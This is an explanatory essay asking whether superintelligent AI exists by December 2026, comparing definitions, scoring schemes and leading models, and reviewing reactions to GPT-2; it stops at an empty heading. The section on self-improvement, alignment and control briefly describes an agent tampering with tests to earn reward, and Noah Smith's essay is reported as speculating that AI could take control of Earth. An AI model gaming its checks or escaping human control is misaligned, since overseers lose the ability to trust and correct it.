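# Does superintelligent AI exist yet, and is it too early to talk about controlling it?

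## The three questions and the terms they turn on

Superintelligence is a possible kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outdo the best human minds at nearly every mental task. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) thinks the mathematician I. J. Good may have been the first to set out the idea, when he wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have both predicted superintelligence within years, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

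Arguments about superintelligence often mix three questions: whether it exists now, how near it is, and whether it is too early to discuss controlling it. Answering the first requires comparing what present systems can do with a definition of superintelligence. Answering the second requires trends and forecasts, which are less reliable. The third depends partly on when superintelligence might arrive, but also on how long preparations would take and what they would cost.

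People can consistently believe, whether or not they are right, that superintelligent AI does not exist yet, that it may arrive soon, and that it is not too early to talk about controlling it. OpenAI's own leaders are an example. On 30 November 2026 Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people in ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they wrote of looking "ahead to superintelligence", so they do not think they have it. Altman suggested in 2024 that it could arrive "in a few thousand days", and three thousand days is a little over eight years. Both want companies to commit to limits now. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026) reported that they would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to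 show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, or who would check.

Two months earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had similarly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Other combinations of views on timing and control are just as consistent. Someone can expect superintelligence in fifty years and want work on control to start tomorrow, or expect it in five and think that nobody will have anything useful to say about control until engineers know what the machine looks like.

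### What counts as superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's book, which describes it on page 22 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". The quotation is taken from the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book. This definition excludes a system that is only slightly better than people, and one that is brilliant at algebra but very bad at planning a project. It concerns only performance at mental work, so a superintelligence need not have a body, feelings, or a mind that works like a human's.

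The wording is loose in places, since "humans" could mean typical people or the best specialists. In a sceptical lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) discussed another of Bostrom's definitions, in which superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This version is stricter about whom AI must outperform but less strict about breadth, because it requires "many" domains rather than "virtually all". Writers now mostly combine the stricter parts of both. Scientific American, for instance, describes a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, though without Bostrom's "greatly". In the strict sense, superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of mental work.

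It helps to separate how good a system is at one thing from how many things it is good at. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, set out a scale for performance within a single domain:

- Subhuman: worse than most people.
- Par-human: about as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than everyone most of the time, and better than most people all of the time.
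- Strongly superhuman: better than everyone by a significant margin.
- Optimal: as good as it is possible to be.

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. "Optimal" covers trivial cases such as noughts and crosses, where a careful adult can always force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

### Artificial general intelligence

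Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It roughly means AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, though definitions vary in their details. The best-known definition, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported that wording in April 2018.

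OpenAI defines AGI by performance at paid work, while Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance at thinking in general. OpenAI wrote "most" where Bostrom wrote "virtually all", and even a slight advantage over humans is enough. OpenAI also requires the system to be "highly autonomous", a condition Bostrom left out, meaning that it works without somebody steering each step. A system that did most jobs slightly better than the people who now hold them would be AGI under the Charter but fall well short of superintelligence. The Charter does not specify whether physical work counts, which matters a good deal because plumbing and nursing are economically valuable too.

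The company has not always kept to this wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the reference to work and is harder to check. Euronews (2026) compared the Charter with the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026. Those principles refer to society coming to terms with "each successive level of AI capability", which is more like a series of stages than a single endpoint.

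Other companies define AGI differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) found no agreed definition and lists several. Google's requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has said that many people see AGI as the point where an AI can match human performance at all tasks. One company therefore requires AI to outperform people, while another requires it only to match them, and none of these definitions specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an exceptional one. Researchers have since devised scoring schemes to make AGI measurable.

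The Charter is also an early example of the three questions being answered separately. OpenAI called the timeline to AGI uncertain, and nobody claimed to have built it. The company still promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

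### Why a chess engine is neither

Computers have been superhuman at particular tasks for decades. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess programs have improved since. In 2014 Bostrom listed checkers, backgammon, Othello and Scrabble among the games in which programs had overtaken the best players.

In the late 1950s, several experts thought that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. This was reasonable, because great chess seemed to need abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps some insight into the opponent, and a machine with all of those would surely be good at much else. But programmers found that a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough. Bostrom writes of the resulting machine, "It plays chess; it can do no other." On Yudkowsky's scale, it is strongly superhuman in one domain and useless in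 the rest, so it meets neither Bostrom's definition nor OpenAI's. Fletcher and Khan make the same point with more ordinary examples. A search engine can retrieve more facts than any person can recall, and a spreadsheet calculates faster than any person, but nobody calls either of them AGI.

Today's leading AI systems are harder to classify, because a single one can write software, translate, summarise a contract and work on a proof. Their ability is broad but jagged, meaning far above people at some tasks and below them at others. The way developers make these systems helps explain their breadth.

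### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts the next piece of a text, typically a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every piece that could follow, and a good model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris". To produce a longer answer, software picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

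Developers begin with pretraining, the broadest stage of training. They have the network predict, piece by piece, far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's numbers so that the pieces that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Nobody has to write out the right answers, because the text already contains them. Since the text covers history, law, chemistry and a great deal of computer code, a network that gets better at predicting it learns something about all of those subjects.

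Perplexity, the measure Altman and Brockman favour for their proposed limits, shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next piece of text a probability of one in eight on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8. If the average is one in four, its perplexity is 4, which is better. According to Constantin, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

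After pretraining, a model continues documents, which doesn't always make it helpful. If you ask it a question, it may add five more, as if it were writing an exam paper. So developers train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever scored well. The method is much older than today's language models. In 1992 Gerry Tesauro's program TD-Gammon reached championship level at backgammon by playing against itself. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times, without seeing any human games. It then defeated earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players.

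In pretraining, a model learns from what people have written, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts, so it can arrive at methods that nobody ever wrote down. But somebody has to provide a way to score those attempts. This is easiest for verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing code that passes a set of tests or a formal proof that a checking program accepts.

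A language model on its own only returns text, however well trained it is. It becomes an agent when developers run it in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. The model issues commands, such as to open a file, search the web or run a program. The surrounding software carries out each command, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next step. If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and can try to fix it. In the Scientific American article, the writer typed a request into a phone during a walk, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a working website ready before the walk was over.

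### Self-improvement, alignment and control

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Some writers reserve the term for the extreme case. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, uses it for models that build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. The loop is also a practical concern for companies. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new top model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

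Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Reinforcement learning shows why this takes work. An agent rewarded whenever a program passes its tests can earn that reward by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the program as intended.

Control means that people remain able to direct, correct and stop an AI system, whatever its goals. It matters most when alignment has failed, or when nobody can tell whether it has. Concern about control is as old as the idea of superintelligence. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

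### The leading models in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places Fable and Astra at the top of a capabilities index maintained by the research group Epoch AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares both with Google's Gemini 4 Neon on work in fields such as chip design, law and biology. People use these models for software engineering, financial analysis and scientific research, often as agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes large software migrations and the design of electronic devices. The company also offers Fable's underlying model, under the name Mythos, to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedicine.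 *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks and finds Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about as good for most others.

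## Whether any present system fits a definition of superintelligence

No publicly known AI system meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because even the best still do worse than ordinary people at some kinds of mental work. Some serious writers nonetheless argue that language models now match human intelligence, which would make them AGI, and others argue that the models already exceed it. The first claim could easily be true and the second false, but people often cite evidence for the first as though it supported the second.

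### The claim that AI has reached human level

The best-known argument that some AI systems are already generally intelligent appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Chen and colleagues grant that any exact cut-off would be arbitrary. But they argue that people judge each other to be generally intelligent from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without a cut-off and without looking inside anyone's head, and that the same evidence should count for machines. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

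Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes in an article about their comment. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. Judges in a 2025 experiment took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues placed the models of early 2026 in the first two tiers only. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, so the third tier now looks less remote, but a breakthrough in one field is little evidence of broad ability.

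Chen also complains that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence". Individual people have general intelligence without being superintelligent. So even if the Nature comment is right in every detail, it doesn't support the claim that superintelligence exists.

In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that an enormous look-up table, listing a reply to every possible typed input, could pass any conversational test without being intelligent at all. On this view, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as how good they are. This is a real problem for behavioural tests of intelligence, but it matters less for Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns only performance.

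Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that the authors are inconsistent in defining general intelligence by what humans can do but dismissing the demand for bodily skills as a bias in favour of humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly accuses them of slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI" partway through.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores are poor evidence of it. They cite a comparison of how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. People and models often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. Their historical claim is weaker, because the meaning of AGI was never quite so settled. Musser,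 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes even the first large language models as general, though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, therefore thinks AGI arrived with those models.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd thinks that AI falls short of the most prominent definitions of AGI. He compares models with people who are skilled at a task, since employers don't hire people at random. The models of early 2026 could complete coding tasks that take several hours, but they struggled with projects lasting more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They were also bad at running a vending machine while somebody tried to scam them. Developers have since replaced those models, so some of the weaknesses Todd lists may no longer exist.

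Todd also objects to the label, calling the insistence that AGI is already here "rhetorically deflationary". If AGI has arrived and life goes on much as before, people may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and stop preparing for the systems that Todd is worried about. The label could still be accurate even if it had this effect. Others have used it to raise the alarm. *AGI is Here* (2026), a forum post, called the models of February 2026 "minimum viable AGI" because they could reason, plan, pursue goals and attempt most human tasks, and the author hoped that readers would push for more time to work on safety. One reader raised a concern similar to Todd's, that people would be underwhelmed and ignore later warnings.

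Companies have an interest in the label too. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this answer in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. In November, a clip spread online in which Altman seemed to announce AGI. According to 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), a Chinese news report, people had taken the remark out of context, and Altman had said that there is no clear line between having AGI and not having it.

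### The claim that superintelligence is already here

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the bolder claim in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay from early 2026 that Asia Times republished. Long before language models existed, computers could calculate and memorise far better than any person. They lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognise complex patterns, which language models now supply at roughly human level. Smith argues that the combination is superhuman. An AI system can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, be expert in every subject at once and work on a proof without sleeping, none of which a person can do.

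Smith acknowledges that AI is still worse than people at some tasks but thinks this is irrelevant. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't intelligent, and humans still took over the planet. Smith bets that AI could take control of Earth today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated chain for producing more AI.

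That "if" is a large one because long-term memory is a mental ability, and by including it Smith concedes one of the gaps between present models and superintelligence. The analogy with animals does show that a system could be dangerous without being better at everything, but a dangerous system isn't necessarily superintelligent. A reader of Smith's blog, Noahpinion, replied that a jagged system, well below human level at many common-sense tasks, is not what people usually mean by "superintelligence".

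Another possible defence of Smith's claim is that people may already be close to the best that anything could be at judgement, taste and conversation, so no machine could greatly exceed them there. Yudkowsky's scale allows for this, because a system that is as good as possible at something counts as optimal even if it doesn't outperform anyone. But Smith puts the ceiling near the most thoughtful and eloquent humans and describes the scientific reasoning of present AI as that of "a fairly smart human", so AI has not reached the ceiling, even if one exists.

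Use of the word is spreading regardless. Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX replaced "AI" with "superintelligence" on earnings calls in autumn 2026, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. In a later essay at Noahpinion, Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks that superintelligence arrived and few people noticed because it was "kind of incremental". Todd fears a similar reaction to AGI, though superintelligence is supposed to mean far more.

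### Faster machines and larger teams

Smith's argument is strongest when set beside two special forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. (Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.)

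Present models are fast. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer whom Musser also interviewed, finds that Astra does nothing he couldn't do alone, but does it faster. Yet Bostrom requires a speed superintelligence to do *everything* that a human intellect can. Speed doesn't help with a task that a model would get wrong however long it ran, so a model that is a thousand times faster than people at most mental tasks but incapable of the rest doesn't qualify.

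Teams are more promising, since developers can run thousands of copies of one model as agents. A reply to *AGI is Here* suggests treating such a group as a single system, with one agent planning, another checking whether the rest are stuck in a loop, and others joining or leaving as the work requires. Using many agents can make up for a lot of individual weakness. Suppose one attempt at a hard problem succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%.

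But this calculation holds only if somebody can pick out the one good answer. A proof-checking program can do that for a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for a business strategy. Copies of the same model also have the same training, so they tend to share blind spots. If one copy has no chance of solving a problem, neither do 500 copies. Large teams should therefore do best on work that divides into parts and is easy to check. Smith quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on this kind of work, in which AI tries twenty techniques on a thousand problems and solves the ones where a technique works.

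Bostrom's comparison also includes companies and scientific communities, because they are existing cognitive systems. A team of agents would have to vastly outperform them in many very general domains. Outperforming every individual researcher would not be enough. Present teams are not close to doing this across such a range of domains, though they are much closer in mathematics and software than in, say, running a hospital.

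### Whether "surpass" has one meaning

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, argue that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. They were replying to Altman, who said in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts to improve itself at great speed.

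In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this idea in more detail, treating intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list them or decide how much each should count. Any overall score therefore depends on a choice of weights, and other weights that are about as plausible can give a very different result. They would drop the familiar sequence from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence and instead call AI "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike anything people are used to.

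This is an equally good objection to saying that AI is now smarter than people overall and to saying that it is less intelligent than a child. It mostly doesn't apply to I. J. Good's and Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, because a system that far outdid the best humans at every mental task would come out ahead under any choice of weights. Weights only matter when a system is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, as present models are. Superintelligence is therefore clearer than AGI in this respect, although "virtually all" leaves some room to argue about which exceptions are acceptable.

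Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system will appear, because they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human minds and AI work differently. That prediction about technology could be wrong even if they are right about measurement. Their view also implies that a bizarre mistake on a simple task doesn't prove that a present model lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it, and that a high IQ test score doesn't prove that a model has broad abilities.

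### How researchers score general ability

*Levels of AGI*, an influential 2023 scheme from researchers at Google DeepMind, rates systems on how many tasks they can do and how well they do them compared with skilled humans. As Todd describes the scheme, "competent AGI" performs at the 50th percentile of skilled people, "expert AGI" at the 90th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. The tasks must cover a wide range of non-physical work, including planning and judging one's own performance. The paper's 2025 update still put the best systems at "emerging AGI", below the competent level. Because "a wide range" is not a fixed list, careful people could place the same model at different levels.

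DeepMind's top level also omits Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence "greatly" exceed humans, so a system could qualify by outperforming everyone by a small margin. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to quantify the margin. By its definition, as Todd reports it, a superintelligence must beat the best humans by twice as much as those humans beat the median professional, at nearly every kind of mental work. If the median professional scored 50 on a hypothetical scale and the best human scored 80, a superintelligence would have to score 140. The group uses a separate term, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", for a system at least as good as top experts at virtually everything.

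*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the open-ended list of tasks with a fixed one. It defines AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of skills on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total and divided into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each. Testers add up the percentages an AI earns to get its "AGI score", with 100% meaning AGI.

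The scheme gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, a total of 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, a total of 57%:

| Domain (10% available in each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
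| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in two domains and zero in storing new long-term memories. These scores are more than a year old, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, running as an agent, would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

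A perfect score would still not indicate superintelligence. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that can do ordinary calculus and algebra gets the same full marks in mathematics as one that proves new theorems. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI. Their scheme can identify a weakness that rules out superintelligence, but it can't measure how far a system exceeds people.

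The total can also hide a serious weakness. A hypothetical system that got 90% of the marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would score (9 × 90% + 0%) ÷ 10, or 81%, which sounds close to AGI. It would still fail any definition that demands every domain. It would arguably fall short of "virtually all" domains too, because a great deal of other work depends on memory. The system could not learn a job over several months, for instance, because it would keep nothing from one week to the next.

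A second invented system, with 81% in every domain, would get the same total and be far more useful as a colleague. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that an average alone gives the same score to systems that behave differently, so it can't predict how they will do on a different mix of tasks. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The second system would still get 81%, but the first system and GPT-5 would both get zero. Both formulas are reasonable, and their different results illustrate the arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain about.

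### Whether the abilities go together

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a common factor behind performance on different mental tests, rather than the number of abilities someone has. Charles Spearman proposed this factor, *g*, in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that claims about AGI should be tested against this meaning. If AI is becoming more general in this sense, a single factor should explain a growing share of the differences between models.

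Krakauer analysed the scores of 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks as if they were people's test scores. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. In people, this first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, it accounted for 90%. When Krakauer analysed four benchmarks by period, the figure peaked at 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models specifically to reason at length. A second factor seemed to emerge, separating models that are good at long searches for a solution from those that are good at broad recall.

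The fall is suggestive, but the last figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component has to explain at least a third of the variation. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor. The earlier peak may also be inflated, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, and that alone makes scores rise together. Even 64% is slightly above the usual human range.

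A strong general factor would justify guessing about untested abilities, but it wouldn't show that models are highly intelligent, because a group of weak models could produce one too. If abilities rise together, a model that is brilliant at mathematics is probably good at much else. The case for present superintelligence relies heavily on that kind of inference. If abilities are becoming less correlated, we can infer less about a model's planning or judgement from its superhuman mathematics.

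### How present systems compare with each definition

The leading models of December 2026 meet some of the looser definitions and none of the strict ones:

| Definition | What it requires | Present systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone, in Musser | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Meet it |
| General intelligence, in Chen and colleagues | Almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do | Unclear: it depends on how many exceptions "almost" allows |
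| DeepMind's "competent AGI" | The level of the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Unclear: DeepMind's 2025 answer was no, but models have improved |
| AGI, in Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's ability in all ten domains | Fail: models still do not learn new things lastingly as people do |
| AGI, in OpenAI's Charter | High autonomy, and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | Fail: they cannot do most jobs without people steering them |
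| AI Futures' "top-human-expert-dominating AI" | At least the level of top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Fail: they are below experts at too many |
| Superintelligence, in Smith's essay | Roughly human-level language and reasoning, with a computer's speed and memory | Meet it |
| Bostrom's speed superintelligence | Everything a human intellect can do, much faster | Fail: they are fast, but cannot do everything |
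| Bostrom's collective superintelligence | Many intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system in many very general domains | Fail: teams do best where work is easy to divide and check |
| DeepMind's superintelligence | Better performance than every human across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Fail: skilled people still beat them at many |
| Bostrom's general definition | Performance that greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains of interest | Fail: their lead covers only some domains |
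| AI Futures' superintelligence | A lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Fail: they have no such lead at most tasks |

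## What people said about GPT-2, and how it has aged

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It could continue almost any opening in fluent English, and people soon argued about how dangerous it was, whether it understood anything, and whether larger versions would lead to general intelligence. Many of their claims were specific enough to check now, nearly eight years later.

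Claims about GPT-2's abilities, its dangers and the method behind it should be judged separately. Someone could be right that GPT-2 understood nothing and still be wrong about what a much larger model of the same kind would do. None of the writers discussed here thought that GPT-2 itself was superintelligent. The forum post *Implications of GPT-2* came closest. Its author imagined a later version that could pass for a human in typed conversation, and called this line of models "a source of superintelligence".

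### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. To get text of decent quality, they collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and that had earned at least three points from other users. This gave them about 8 million documents.

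OpenAI's researchers then tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been specially trained for. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, because people on the web often write that before a summary. To get a translation, they gave the model some pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, followed by a new sentence and another equals sign. Web text happens to contain many examples of such tasks, such as a French quotation followed by its meaning in English, so a model that gets better at predicting the text should also learn to translate to some extent.

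GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction. In one of them, a model has to predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on that test, a measure of prediction error, from 99.8 to 8.6.

GPT-2 was much worse at practical tasks. Its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and they sometimes got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and named California as the largest US state. Its translations from French were a surprise, because the researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through. But the translations were still far worse than those of the best systems that had learned without translated examples. Radford and colleagues called the model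 "far from use-able" for practical purposes.

The most important result was that performance generally rose with the number of parameters across the four versions Radford and colleagues trained. The largest version answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest, and even it had not yet learned everything it could from the text. A bigger model was the obvious next step, and much of the later argument was about how much making models bigger could improve them.

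### The fear of misuse

In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, about 8% of the size of the full model according to MIT Technology Review. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was right. It also expected that other researchers would be able to build their own copies, so the most it could hope for was some extra time.

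In May OpenAI turned the decision into a policy of staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and looking for signs of misuse after each. A version with 345 million parameters came out that month and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI planned to release the full model a few months later unless its research partners found a problem or somebody misused the August version. But two graduate students at Brown University used free research credits on Google's cloud service to train a replica of the full model. They published it that same August, so withholding the original protected very little from then on.

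OpenAI released the full model in November, and little harm seems to have come of it, which made the fear look exaggerated. At the time, the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detection program caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

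One reason for the lack of harm is probably that GPT-2 was too unreliable to save a propagandist much work. OpenAI found that it took a few tries to get a good sample, and that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about half the samples were reasonable. Somebody had to read them all and throw out the bad ones. Later models mostly removed the need for this, and since 2024 OpenAI has reported banning accounts that used them in covert influence campaigns. So the company was right about how language models would be misused, but expected it several years too early.

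Many researchers had objected from the beginning. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academics who study language processing had reacted mostly negatively. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to get attention.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had a more mixed view, though she is sometimes remembered as one of these critics. In November, Mitchell (2019) complained in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* of an "overwrought headline" about an AI too dangerous to release to the public. That wording came from the press, and OpenAI's own was milder, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Mitchell then prompted the half-size version of GPT-2 with the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After several tries, she got a confident paragraph supporting the claim, with links to two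 real but unrelated scientific papers, and she began to see why OpenAI had hesitated.

Serious harm from GPT-2 would have undermined her complaint, and there is no record of any on the scale the headlines suggested. But she was complaining about one model and how newspapers described it. Some people now cite GPT-2 as proof that warnings about AI are always false alarms. That is a much broader claim, and later misuse of AI contradicts it.

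How alarmed people were also had little to do with how capable a model was. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The blogger nostalgebraist could not remember anyone asking why it had no staged release. OpenAI did keep the model on its own computers, though, and didn't open access to everybody until November 2021.

### Readers who are not paying attention

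In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), the blogger Sarah Constantin wrote that the GPT-2 samples OpenAI had published in February all looked normal when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she concentrated. A news report about unicorns gave the animals a single distinctive horn and then, a sentence later, four. In a fantasy story, the morning mist cleared "and the day turned to dusk". A few people she knew couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot".

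Constantin's claim would be wrong if casual readers usually noticed that something was off, but the evidence from 2019 mostly supports her. Cornell University researchers working with OpenAI asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model's text averaged 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for a version about a quarter of its size. Her claim needs less correction than any other made about GPT-2 that month, although credible text isn't quite the same as text that seems human, and OpenAI had hand-picked the samples she read.

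Her advice has aged less well. She hoped people would learn to read attentively, since that was enough to recognize machine-written text. It no longer is, because the judges who mostly took GPT-4.5 for a human in 2025 were trying to tell the difference. She also thought explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning at the time. This was fair in 2019, and she didn't say it would stay true.

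### Marcus's failed prompts

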